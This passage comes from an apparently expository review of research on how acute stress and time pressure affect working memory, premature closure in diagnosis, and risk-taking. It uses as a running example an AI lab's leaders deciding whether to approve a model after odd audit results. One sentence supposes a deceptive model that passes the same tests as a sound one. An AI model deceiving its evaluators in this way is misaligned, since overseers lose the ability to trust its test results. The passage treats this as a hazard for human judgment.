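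Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original classification of the disputed test as a cognitive inhibition task. Scores on the test correlate with scores on tests of sustained attention and not with classic measures of response inhibition, which is a good reason to keep the classification. Shields also pointed out that stress had affected the test much as it affected the other cognitive inhibition tasks. This argument is close to circular, because the dispute was about whether stress affects the two kinds of task differently. Shields still agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition was undecided.

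### Why the average effects are small

As the first section explained, some people in any "stressed" group are hardly stressed, and they pull the average effect towards zero. The effect also depends on how difficult the task is. It averaged −0.30 for demanding working memory tasks and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for easier ones. People doing an easy task probably have capacity to spare. The lab leaders in the ten-day example are doing a demanding task if they try to remember every odd audit result while arguing about what might explain each one, and a written list could make it easier.

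Shields and colleagues also mixed mild and severe stressors, grading severity from 0 (such as a distressing video) to 4 (such as an hour of mock imprisonment by an enemy). The effect on working memory grew by about 0.13 with each step.

Studies that scored higher on what the researchers called precision also found larger effects. A study gained points for excluding people who smoked, were ill or took medication, for giving participants time to settle, and for using a severe stressor. It lost points for each mental task that came before the one of interest. The researchers estimated that the effect for a demanding task in a high-precision study was −0.52, more than twice the overall average. Shields and Yonelinas (2018) later cited the link with precision as a reason for more rigorous experiments. But the score combines careful methods with severe stress, so severe stress may explain some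 of the increase. The researchers also picked the strongest predictors from the same data, which tends to exaggerate their effects.

Small samples help explain why individual studies disagree. Shields and colleagues calculated that an experiment would need 688 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect on cognitive inhibition. The studies of inhibition in their analysis had about 50 people each. Studies of that size will often miss a small effect, and chance can make it appear to run in the opposite direction.

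The analysis provides limited evidence about experts at work because its estimates come mostly from young adults doing one unfamiliar task at a time. In all but three studies, the average participant was between 18 and 29 years old. The analysis excluded dual tasks because they require working memory and flexibility together, but many jobs also require both. Stress may impair an experienced doctor less than these participants because much of the work is routine, or more because the threat is real and several tasks compete for attention.

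Steiner's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Impact of Acute Stress on Learning*, found an effect of similar size on learning. The main analysis compared stressed groups with controls in 17 studies and gave a *g* of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.14). Many of the tasks required people to learn by trial and error which choices were rewarded. A person judging a new kind of system has to do something similar, though usually with fewer trials and slower feedback.

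### Prefrontal control and the shift to habits

The usual explanation for these effects, as summarised in *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, is that the body's fast and slow responses to stress reduce control by the prefrontal cortex and enhance the function of the amygdala, a brain structure that helps to detect threats. A person in this state would be vigilant, but worse at holding a complicated argument in mind.

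Brain imaging evidence for this account is mixed. Shields and colleagues cite one study in which stress reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex during a working memory task, and two in which it increased activity there. Genetic differences between the participants may explain the conflict. More activity also doesn't necessarily mean better control, since people may have been working harder to reach the same result.

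Cortisol does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, giving people the hormone should have the same effect as stressing them. Even a fairly small dose raises cortisol four or five times as much as a stressor does, yet the average effect across all executive tasks was 0.03 for doses and −0.15 for stress. Working memory improved a little more than an hour after a dose, which fits the idea that the slow effects of cortisol restore prefrontal function. After a stressor, however, the impairment grew as the delay lengthened, which suggests that recovery from a real stressor involves more than cortisol. Shields and colleagues mention inflammatory proteins, which peak later than cortisol, and rumination, since people who have just given a bad speech may still be thinking about it. The link with delay is tentative because it disappeared once they took precision into account.

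Cortisol may still affect how well people know when they are wrong. In the hydrocortisone experiment, the drug (cortisol given as a medicine) lowered metacognitive efficiency. Metacognitive efficiency is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes, adjusted for their skill at the task. A person whose metacognitive efficiency fell could become harder to advise even if they made no more errors than before.

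The prefrontal account also predicts that stressed people will rely more on habit. Psychologists test whether an action is habitual or goal-directed by making its reward less attractive. For example, someone learns to press one button for chocolate and another for orange juice, then eats chocolate until they no longer want it. If they still press the chocolate button as before, they are acting on habit. In a 2009 experiment by Schwabe and Wolf, which Steiner cites, stress shifted people towards habit.

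Steiner pooled seven effects from six studies that used this method or similar ones. The average correlation between stress and goal-directed control was −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to −0.20. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a *d* of about −0.95, which is large compared with the effects on executive functions. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and by a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. The shift has appeared in more than one experiment, but its size is uncertain and nobody has established when it occurs. The habit of pressing a button for food is very different from a doctor's habits of diagnosis. A habit that suits the situation may also help a stressed expert.

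### Better scores on a decision test

In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) found that stress improved decision-making, although any weakening of working memory and flexibility ought to make it worse. They analysed 119 young adults at the University of California, Davis, of whom 61 went through a group version of the Trier Social Stress Test. The other 58 quietly read a scientific article aloud and did arithmetic that nobody judged. About 15 minutes later, everyone took a test of decision-making competence, which measures, among other things, whether people make the same choice when an option's drawbacks are emphasised instead of its benefits, and whether they know the limits of their knowledge.

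On a scale where the control group averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the stressed group averaged about 106. The effect size was 0.41 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.79), so the true benefit could be considerable or almost nothing. Scores also varied more in the stressed group, which suggests that stress helped some people much more than others. Stressed participants with a larger rise in the adrenal hormone DHEA tended to score higher. DHEA predicted scores better than cortisol, another adrenal hormone, but the correlation does not show that DHEA caused the improvement.

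The setting was favourable because the speech was over, the test put the relevant information in front of people, and they did not have to watch for a cue at the edge of the scene or learn a rule that changed. The researchers suggest that an unpleasant mood may encourage analytical thinking. They also point out that people under stress can know which choice is better and still give in to a tempting one.

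Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, found that stress made choices worse when the best option was less obvious. They tested 57 male students, about half of whom had been stressed by keeping a hand in ice water and singing aloud on camera. In one task, a game about producing oxygen on Mars, the students chose between two systems 250 times. One system always gave 500 units more on the current turn, but choosing the other raised the output of both systems on later turns. Always choosing the first would eventually yield 900 units a turn, compared with 1,400 for always choosing the second. The students had to work this out from the results, and the stressed students chose the better long-term system less often.

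## Premature closure: stopping the search too early

The stressed students in the oxygen game may have settled on the system with the quick reward before learning what the other one could do. Doctors and psychologists call this premature closure, which means accepting an answer before checking the reasonable alternatives. It is a fault in how a search ends, so it can't be identified just from whether the answer was right.

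### Stopping early and stopping too early

In premature closure, a person stops searching before examining the alternatives. Anchoring, by contrast, means starting from an initial figure or impression and moving too little from it. A doctor who anchors may examine five other diagnoses and give all of them too little weight. Confirmation bias means looking mainly for evidence that fits what one already believes, or discounting evidence that doesn't, and it can distort a search that lasts for months.

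*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* reports on 67 sessions in which interns treated simulated patients and researchers recorded each kind of error separately. Anchoring and premature closure tended to occur together (*p* = 0.005). Anchoring was also associated with a later diagnosis, which suggests that it differs from stopping the search early.

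Stopping early can also be reasonable. In one case from ALQahtani (2021), *The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents*, a 38-year-old man who has had ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, for 12 years comes to hospital with bloody diarrhoea that began after six days on an antibiotic. The correct diagnosis is pseudomembranous colitis, a bowel infection that typically follows antibiotics, but a flare-up of his ulcerative colitis is the obvious answer.

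Suppose that a test would settle the question but delay treatment by a day, which does each patient 1 unit of harm. Treating an infection as a flare-up does 20 units. With these invented figures, the harm per 100 patients is:

| Patients with the infection | Doctor stops at "flare-up" | Doctor tests first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 (no recent antibiotic) | 40 | 100 |
| 30 in 100 (recent antibiotic) | 600 | 100 |

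Stopping at "flare-up" and continuing to look for an infection do equal harm when 5 patients in 100 have the infection. Stopping is the right choice when 2 in 100 have it and a serious mistake when 30 do. The doctor cannot know which odds apply without asking about antibiotics, which takes a few seconds, so the question is worth asking in either case.

Even the reasonable decision to stop leads to two wrong diagnoses in every hundred. If an error-review committee examines those two cases, it will see that the doctor never tested for infection and may well call it premature closure.

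### Seizing and freezing

People sometimes stop searching too early even when they have plenty of time left. The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski explains this by the need for closure, the wish for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. According to *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), it is both a lasting trait that varies between people and a state that situations can bring on. In *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004), Kruglanski argues that the need grows whenever an answer becomes more useful or further thought more unpleasant. A deadline can therefore raise it, as can noise, fatigue or a dull task.

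The need for closure works in two phases. While people have no answer, they urgently want one and seize on early information that seems to provide it. Once they have an answer, they want to keep it, so they freeze on it and give later information little weight. Because people are open to new ideas only in the first phase, a warning might have more effect the day before a manager forms a view than the day after.

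Wanting a particular answer is different from wanting any answer. People who want a particular answer stop searching early when they like what they have found and keep looking when they don't. Kruglanski describes experiments by Ditto and Lopez in which people told they had an invented enzyme deficiency took longer to accept that their test was complete than people told they did not have it.

The need for closure also affects how many alternatives people think of. Mayseless and Kruglanski showed people close-up photographs of parts of everyday objects, such as a comb, from odd angles and asked them to list what each might be. Those told that clear-cut opinions were a sign of intelligence listed fewer possibilities than a control group. In other experiments, people with a heightened need for closure were more confident in their answers although they had considered less. Kruglanski's explanation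 is that people who have thought of few rivals to an answer have few reasons to doubt it, so if he is right, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have searched enough.

People with a high need for closure also look for less useful evidence. When Kruglanski and Mayseless asked people to judge whether someone was an architect, those high in this need preferred to ask about typical features of architects, such as creativity. Those who wanted to avoid closure preferred questions that would distinguish an architect from, say, a painter. A lab leader in a hurry might likewise ask for more tests that a sound model and a deceptive one would both pass.

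### Time pressure, first impressions and accountability

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) tested the effects of time pressure in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and numerical anchors, and that people would do so less if they expected someone to evaluate their judgment.

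In the experiment on first impressions, participants judged a person from a series of facts. People often give early facts more weight than later ones, even though the order should not matter. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. Kruglanski later reported that the effect was larger under time pressure and smaller when participants knew they would have to account for their judgments.

The anchoring experiment was about estimating probabilities. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds only about 48% of the time. People tend to overestimate such chances, apparently because they start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. If each of seven parts has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 52%, and people tend to guess too low. Time pressure generally made both errors worse, and accountability reduced them.

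Later experiments in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* confirmed the pattern for first impressions. However, most of this research comes from Kruglanski and his collaborators, and the participants formed opinions on matters in which they had no expertise.

*On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* reports that students who had just taken a long final exam relied more on first impressions than rested students did, but that the difference disappeared when the researchers held the students accountable. The tired students must therefore have had some mental capacity left to use later information, which counts against the simpler explanation that tired or hurried people lack it.

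Accountability is not a dependable remedy, though. Tetlock and his co-authors point to evidence that people who must justify themselves may take the position their audience will most readily accept. For example, an employee who knows what the chief executive hopes to hear can seize on that answer.

### Threat without a time limit

Keinan (1987) tested whether stress makes people stop searching early even when they have no time limit. He gave 101 undergraduates decision problems on a computer that let him see which alternatives they looked at. Some students faced a threat they could control, some faced a threat they could not control, and the rest faced no threat. The threatened students were significantly more likely to answer before considering every alternative, and they scanned the alternatives less systematically.

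This is unusually direct evidence of premature closure, because Keinan could observe which alternatives a student had skipped, and lack of time could not have been the reason for skipping them. Whether the students could control the threat made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives also correlated with whether they solved the problems correctly, although this does not prove that poor scanning caused the mistakes.

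The disorderly search resembles what Irving Janis and Leon Mann called hypervigilance in their 1977 theory of decisions under conflict. In this near-panic state, a person sees serious risks in every option and believes there is too little time to find a better one. The person searches frantically, jumping between options, and grabs whichever seems to offer immediate relief. Someone who believes there is enough time searches carefully, a state Janis and Mann called vigilance.

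Hypervigilance overlaps with seizing but is nearly the opposite of freezing, since a panicking person may drop an answer as quickly as they took it up. Keinan's results also fit the theory only in part. In the theory, a shortage of time brings on hypervigilance, but his students searched in a hypervigilant way without one, so threat may be enough.

*Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) tested the theory's broader claim that people search most carefully under moderate stress. Executives from 263 manufacturing companies answered questionnaires about opening or expanding a plant. Only one of four measures of careful search, the number of alternatives considered, was related to stress in roughly the predicted way, and the relationship was weak. This is some evidence against the theory, but planning a plant is slow and probably brought few of the executives close to panic.

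### How often doctors stop too early

Studies of diagnostic error regularly rank premature closure among the most common faults. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that Graber and colleagues classified 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found that faults in thinking contributed to about three-quarters of them. Premature closure was the most common of these faults. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* lists it among the three most frequent types of fault, along with misidentification and faulty understanding of the context. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, physicians reviewed their own errors and most often chose anchoring, premature closure and availability bias (judging by what comes easily to mind) from a list of ten.

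These rankings are less informative than they look. The researchers studied only wrong diagnoses, so they could not count how often doctors stopped just as early and were right. Knowing the correct diagnosis also makes it easier to see which alternative the doctor should have checked. And the categories overlap. The Japanese survey defined anchoring as clinging to a first thought without considering other possibilities, which describes premature closure equally well.

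Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to measure early stopping directly. They asked 58 medical students to diagnose 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail, such as a history of prostate cancer in a patient with liver cirrhosis. Diagnoses scored 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

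| Misleading detail | Average score | Errors that matched the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the start | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 |

When the detail came early, the students read the case about 11% faster and did much worse. When it came late, they also made more mistakes, but their reading speed did not differ significantly from normal. The researchers take the faster reading as a sign of premature closure, but concede that the students may have kept reading only to confirm their first idea. The experiment cannot show what time pressure does, because the researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and added that first impressions are often correct.

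### Time pressure and diagnostic accuracy

ALQahtani and colleagues tested time pressure in experiments with senior residents, who are doctors in the later years of specialist training. In one experiment, 37 residents in Riyadh diagnosed eight written cases. After each case, the computer showed 18 of them coloured bars suggesting that they were behind schedule. These residents worked only slightly faster than the other 19, taking 97 seconds rather than 108 on a straightforward case and 191 rather than 205 on a complex one. Accuracy was almost identical in both groups. The residents probably didn't feel much time pressure, so the experiment provides little evidence about its effects.

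In the next experiment, the researchers increased the time pressure. They told 23 residents to imagine a busy emergency room and, after each case, showed them messages such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule", but set no actual deadline. Another 19 residents diagnosed the same cases and saw nothing about time.

| | Under time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 23 | 19 |
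| Seconds per case | 96 | 152 |
| Average score | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.60 |

The difference in scores corresponds to a *d* of about −0.8, which is large. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 42 people, and by a rough calculation the plausible range is −0.2 to −1.5.

ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues then studied 75 senior residents (*Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, 2018). Those under time pressure again did worse. They also reported more stress and thought of fewer possible diagnoses, as Kruglanski's account would predict.

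Other researchers found no such harm. Norman and colleagues (2014), whose study ALQahtani describes, gave residents 20 written cases. They asked one group to be quick without making mistakes and the other to be slow and careful. The quick group took about 30% less time, but both groups got 44 to 45% of the cases right.

Monteiro and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians. The emergency physicians were more accurate than the residents, but the fast and slow groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The study had more than four times as many participants as the Riyadh study, which tested 42 residents, so its results deserve considerable weight.

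In a more recent experiment with about 40 emergency physicians, reported in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, time pressure made the physicians faster but did not significantly affect whether they listed a blood clot in the lung among the possible diagnoses (*p* = 0.09). With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why the results disagree

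ALQahtani and colleagues suggest that time pressure does harm only when the case is moderately difficult and the doctor is moderately experienced. Extra time does not help if a case is too hard, and a more experienced doctor may recognise the answer without it.

Their evidence for this is thin. On their four hardest cases, the effect of time pressure was no longer significant (*p* = 0.08), but it still corresponds to a *d* of more than 0.5. Among the more experienced half of the residents, the effect was close to zero (*p* = 0.65), but that comparison included only about 21 people, too few to rule out a large effect.

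The other studies also fit the suggestion poorly. Norman's residents got about 45% of their cases right, not far below the 0.51 that ALQahtani's unhurried residents scored, so Norman's cases were probably not much harder. His residents were also in their second year of training, while ALQahtani's were in their third or fourth. If inexperience made doctors vulnerable, Norman's residents should have suffered more than ALQahtani's.

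The amount of time saved does not explain the disagreement either. ALQahtani's hurried residents worked about 37% faster than the others, and Norman's about 30% faster. The instructions and feedback differed more. Norman's instructions to the quick group mentioned accuracy twice. ALQahtani's mentioned speed six times and accuracy once, and the feedback repeatedly told residents they were falling behind. Being asked to work quickly may do little harm, but being told repeatedly that one is falling behind may cause stress and a wish to be finished. The residents' reports of stress in the 2018 experiment fit this explanation, but a proper test would require giving both kinds of message to similar doctors with the same cases.

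The evidence also conflicts on whether further thought helps. ALQahtani cites a study of 500 residents taking a certification examination, in which reconsidering a first answer improved accuracy, especially on complex cases. This seems to count against the idea that extra time is useless on hard cases, but it does not necessarily contradict Norman. The examinees could choose which answers to revisit, and presumably chose ones they doubted, whereas Norman's slow group had to take care over everything.

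All of these experiments also used written cases that already included the history, examination findings and test results, so they don't measure any harm that time pressure does while people are still looking for information. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions before and after searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% under low time pressure, but only from 31% to 41% under high time pressure.

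## Acute stress and risk-taking with gains and losses

The doctors in those experiments had to find a correct diagnosis, but many high-stakes decisions also involve choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and two people with the same information can reasonably choose differently. Most people choose a sure gain over a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Stress could change decisions by altering this tendency, even if people interpret the evidence as well as before. Researchers have tested this mostly with small sums of money, and their results conflict.

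### The reflection effect

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they already have. Each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. A simple value function expresses this:

value of gaining *x* = *x*^ρ

value of losing *x* = −λ × *x*^ρ

The exponent ρ (rho) sets how quickly additional units lose importance, and λ (lambda) sets how much more losses matter than gains. With the commonly used exponent of 0.88, a sure gain of 50 has a value of 31.3. A gain of 100 has a value of 57.5, so an even chance of it has half that value, 28.8. People therefore take the sure gain, although both options have the same expected value (the average result over many repeated choices).

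The preference reverses for losses, which psychologists call the reflection effect. A sure loss of 50 has a value of −31.3λ and an even chance of losing 100 has a value of −28.8λ, so people prefer to gamble. At this exponent, the preference for a sure gain is mild, since a person would take any sure sum above 45.5 over an even chance of winning 100.

### What a change in gambling can mean

Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* that almost all earlier researchers had counted only how often people gambled, and that several different changes can alter this count.

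Risk attitude, measured by ρ, is how much a person likes or dislikes uncertainty when they know the odds. Loss aversion, measured by λ, is the extra weight they give to losses. The average participant in the Sokol-Hessner experiment had a ρ of 0.92 and a λ of 2.22. These values imply that such a person would risk losing $10 on a coin toss only if they could win at least about $24.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Someone may accept a bet on an ordinary coin but refuse the same bet on a coin that looks bent.

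Consistency is how reliably a person picks the option they value more. In the model that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues used, it appears as μ (mu):

chance of gambling = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−μ × (value of gamble − value of sure option)))

If μ times the difference in value is 2, the person gambles 88% of the time. If stress halved μ, they would gamble 73% of the time, even though their attitudes to risk and losses had not changed.

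Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, warn that mistakes in choosing can look like a change in preference. For example, a cautious person who prefers the safe option in 16 of 20 choices, but mistakenly picks the other option one time in ten, will make 14.8 safe choices on average and seem bolder than they are. With the same error rate, a bold person who prefers the safe option in only 4 choices will average 5.2 and seem more cautious. If stress only increased errors, it could therefore appear to raise risk-taking in cautious people and lower it in bold people.

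### Five experiments, five results

Porcelli and Delgado (2009) had volunteers choose between financial gambles after putting a hand in cold water, as the Association for Psychological Science's *From Stress to Financial Mess* describes. The stressed volunteers took fewer risks with gains and more with losses, so stress strengthened the reflection effect.

Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), in *Stress effects on framed decisions*, expected the opposite and partly found it. They divided 80 students into four groups of 20. Half of the students went through the Trier Social Stress Test, and then everyone bet on 18 rolls of a die, either to win money or to avoid losing it. In the gains game, a bet on a single number had a one-in-six chance of winning €600, while a bet on four numbers had a four-in-six chance of winning €300. The safer bet therefore won more on average, €200 compared with €100. In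 the losses game, the riskiest bets also had the worst expected value.

Stress made no difference to risk-taking with gains. With losses, the stressed students took fewer risks (*p* = 0.037; *d* ≈ −0.7 by a rough calculation). However, the effect of stress did not differ significantly between losses and gains, so the experiment is weak evidence that stress affects risk-taking only with losses. The risky bets were also poor ones, so the stressed students may have taken fewer of them because they calculated better, whatever their attitude to risk.

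Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, tested 75 people, 55 of whom went through a group version of the Trier test. Each person made 90 choices for real money without learning the outcomes. The stressed group as a whole chose no differently from the controls. The researchers then separated the 26 stressed people whose cortisol had clearly risen from the 29 whose cortisol had not. When only gains were possible, those whose cortisol had risen gambled 54% of the time, compared with 39% for the other stressed people and 41% for the controls. The groups did not differ significantly when only losses were possible, or when a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss.

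That comparison is much weaker evidence than a comparison of randomised groups. Participants were randomly assigned to the stressor, but their cortisol responses were not randomised, and people who like risk may react more strongly to stress. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, a later study, reports in its subtitle that men and women with smaller rises in cortisol made riskier decisions, which is the opposite relationship.

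Buckert and colleagues also tested ambiguity by covering part of the bar that displayed the odds. People with a cortisol response chose the gamble with partly hidden odds 50% of the time and controls chose it 48% of the time, so stress seemed to make no difference. But the alternative was always another gamble, so the test did not measure choices between a gamble with unknown odds and a safe option.

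Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, tested 26 male students two hours after the stressor. The stressed men gambled less with gains, but only when the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value. Stress had no detectable effect on choices about gains when one option had a higher expected value, or on choices about losses.

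Sokol-Hessner and colleagues ran the most careful of the five studies. They tested 120 people on two days, about five days apart. On each day, they randomly assigned each person to hold an arm in ice water or lukewarm water for three minutes. About ten minutes later, the person made 150 choices with real money at stake. Most choices were between getting nothing and taking a gamble with equal chances of winning one amount or losing another, and 30 were between a sure gain and a gamble for a larger one.

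| Measure | Without stress | With stress | Plausible change from stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude (ρ) | 0.92 | 0.92 | −5% to +6% |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 2.22 | 2.19 | −12% to +13% |
| Consistency (μ) | 25.9 | 25.8 | −15% to +17% |

The last column converts the researchers' 95% intervals into percentages. The experiment could detect modest changes, because it detected a rise in loss aversion from 2.22 to 2.57 on the second day, whether or not the person had been in ice water. Having done the task before therefore had a larger effect than the ice water.

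However, the experiment with the null result included no choices between a sure loss and a larger possible loss, and its model used the same exponent for gains and losses. The result therefore does not contradict Pabst and colleagues, who found an effect only with losses.

Charpentier, Hindocha and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion*, found a similar result when the threat was present during the choices. Their 55 participants accepted or refused 50-50 gambles while expecting an electric shock or while safe from one. A model in which threat had no effect on loss aversion fitted the data about nine times better than one in which it did. Participants decided faster under threat but did not choose differently.

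### Task, timing, feedback and sample size

The five experiments differed in almost every way that could have affected their findings, including the options offered, the delay after the stressor and whether people saw the results of their choices.

| Study | Choices began | Results shown | Risk-taking with gains | Risk-taking with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porcelli and Delgado | Straight after cold water | Yes | Lower | Higher |
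| Pabst and colleagues | 10 minutes after the stressor | Yes | No change | Lower |
| Buckert and colleagues | Straight after a half-hour stressor | No | Higher if cortisol rose | No change |
| Yamakawa and colleagues | 2 hours after the stressor | Yes | Lower if options were equal | No change |
| Sokol-Hessner and colleagues | About 10 minutes after cold water | Yes | No change | Not tested alone |

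The tasks did not all measure the same thing. Porcelli and Delgado offered two gambles with equal expected values, so neither choice was a mistake. Pabst and colleagues offered 14 possible bets, some clearly worse than others, and did not pay students according to their choices. A person who struggles with arithmetic under stress could look reckless in the second task but normal in the first.

Timing is a plausible explanation because the body's fast and slow stress responses peak at different times. In the experiment with 40 men from the first section, Pabst and colleagues found more cautious choices 5 and 18 minutes after stress began and riskier ones after 28 minutes. Yamakawa and colleagues suggest that preferences may swing from caution to risk and back over two hours, but an account with that many swings can fit almost any result. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent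 manner* (Bendahan, Goette and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study of 352 people, instead found more risk-taking with gains directly after stress, but not 20 or 45 minutes after it began.

Feedback matters because people who see each result can learn from it, and stress may interfere with that learning without changing their taste for risk. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players have to learn from wins and losses which choices pay. *Effects of Acute Stress on Decision Making* reports that stressed students chose less advantageously in this task than controls, in a sample of 56. But feedback cannot explain the whole disagreement. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found no effect of stress when people saw every result, while Buckert and colleagues found an effect in part of their sample even though people saw no results. Yamakawa and colleagues found that the stressed men's choices did not depend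 more on the previous result.

Sample size may explain more of the disagreement than any of these. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues put the average earlier study at about 60 people, mostly in separate stressed and unstressed groups. If stress has a true effect of *d* = 0.2, a standard calculation gives a study with 30 people per group only about a 12% chance of finding a significant effect. To be significant, the measured effect would have to be above 0.5, at least two and a half times the true effect. Researchers who then test gains and losses separately in men and women make four comparisons, with about a 19% chance of at least one significant result even if stress has no effect.

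To avoid these problems, Parslow and Rose registered their predictions in advance and tested 194 people, half of them after a group version of the Trier test. Everyone made 20 choices between a safer and a riskier coin toss, all with gains. They had predicted more risk-taking under stress, but the stressed group made slightly more safe choices (13.2 compared with 12.7), a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.30). The stressed group also did not make more inconsistent choices. The study was large enough to find a medium effect reliably, though it could have missed a small one.

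Parslow and Rose also listed 16 earlier studies with similar methods. Eight had found more risk-taking in at least some of their participants, six had found less, and 15 had found no effect for at least one group or type of choice.

Starcke and Brand (2016) pooled 32 studies of stress and decision-making and found a small overall shift towards riskier choices, mainly in tasks where taking risks was a poor strategy. A loss of skill would explain that pattern at least as well as a greater taste for risk. According to Parslow and Rose, the meta-analysis found no significant evidence that timing, age or gender explained the differences between studies. Together with the null results from larger studies, the meta-analysis suggests that acute stress has little average effect on attitudes to simple gambles with known odds. There is less evidence on pure losses, which the two most careful experiments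 did not test.

### Waiting for a larger reward

People under stress might also become impatient. Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one must wait for it, and researchers usually describe it with this formula:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × delay)

A person with a *k* of 1 per month values €40 in a month the same as €20 today. If stress raised *k* to 1.5, that €40 would be worth only €16, so they would take €20 now instead.

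Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 14 effects from 11 studies. The average effect was −0.18 standard deviations (95% interval −0.57 to 0.20), which was not significant. The effect did not clearly differ between physical and social stressors, men and women, or real and hypothetical money. Because the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, the title is somewhat stronger than the results support.

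A 2014 meta-analysis of 16 studies had reached the opposite conclusion, finding a moderate-to-large link between stress and impatience. Forbes and colleagues explain that it mixed laboratory stress with questionnaires about stressful lives, and that only a minority of its studies compared stressed people with an unstressed control group. People with more stressful lives may also differ in income, health and many other things that affect how easily they can wait.

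### Days of raised cortisol

Laboratory stressors end within the hour, while a market crisis can last for weeks. *Understanding Risky Behavior* describes a study of traders in the City of London, whose average cortisol rose by 68% over about a week as markets became more volatile. The traders were experts doing their own work, but the rise in cortisol does not show how the hormone affected their trades.

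Kandasamy and colleagues (2014) gave 36 participants hydrocortisone, a drug that raises cortisol, in one period and a placebo in another, without telling them which was which. The participants chose between gambles on a computer. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues report that participants took fewer risks after eight days of raised cortisol. Prolonged stress may therefore make people more cautious even if a single stressful hour does not. However, the drug only raises cortisol and doesn't reproduce the threat, worry or poor sleep of a real crisis.

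Single doses of hormones give less consistent results. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a review of drug experiments, lists doses that raised risk-taking, lowered it or had no effect. Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, found more risky choices after cortisol. According to the review *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, the participants did not become more optimistic about prices, so cortisol seemed to act directly on their appetite for risk. Nearly all such results come from men.

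Time pressure could affect risk-taking even without a threat. Buckert and colleagues cite four studies, including one by Kocher and colleagues (2013), that found different effects of time pressure on gains, losses and mixed gambles. Researchers have rarely measured heart rate or hormones in such studies, so it is hard to tell whether time pressure changed people's choices by giving them less time to think or by causing stress.

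### A lead to keep or a loss to avoid

Suppose the lab in the ten-day example is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If its leaders reject the new model, their work slows and the lead is certain to shrink to three months. If they approve it, they have an even chance of keeping the full lead or losing all of it, because a flawed model would spoil research they would have to repeat.

Two leaders who agree on every fact can lean towards different decisions because they use different reference points. One thinks about how much of the lab's lead it will keep, compares keeping three months for certain with an even chance of keeping six, and tends to reject the model. The other counts all six months as already theirs, compares losing three months for certain with an even chance of losing six, and tends to approve it.

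With the exponent of 0.88, the two leaders would disagree only if rejecting the model left a lead of about 2.7 to 3.3 months. Outside that range, one option is better by enough that both would choose it. Some people have a much stronger reflection effect, and for them the range would be wider.

It is unclear whether stress would widen the disagreement. It would if Porcelli and Delgado's result held for lab leaders, but stress would narrow the disagreement if the result of Pabst and colleagues did. Larger studies that found no effect suggest little change on average, but their participants gambled small sums with known odds, and the leaders do not know the odds that their model is flawed. The leaders' reference points can differ even without stress, and they can check for this before they vote by writing out each option once as months kept and once as months lost.

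## When pressure helps: challenge and threat

Some people do better under pressure, as the stressed students in California did on a test of decision-making competence. The usual explanation is the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an inverted U in which performance improves with arousal up to a point and then gets worse, although the experiment behind the curve studied something much narrower.

### Forty mice and two boxes

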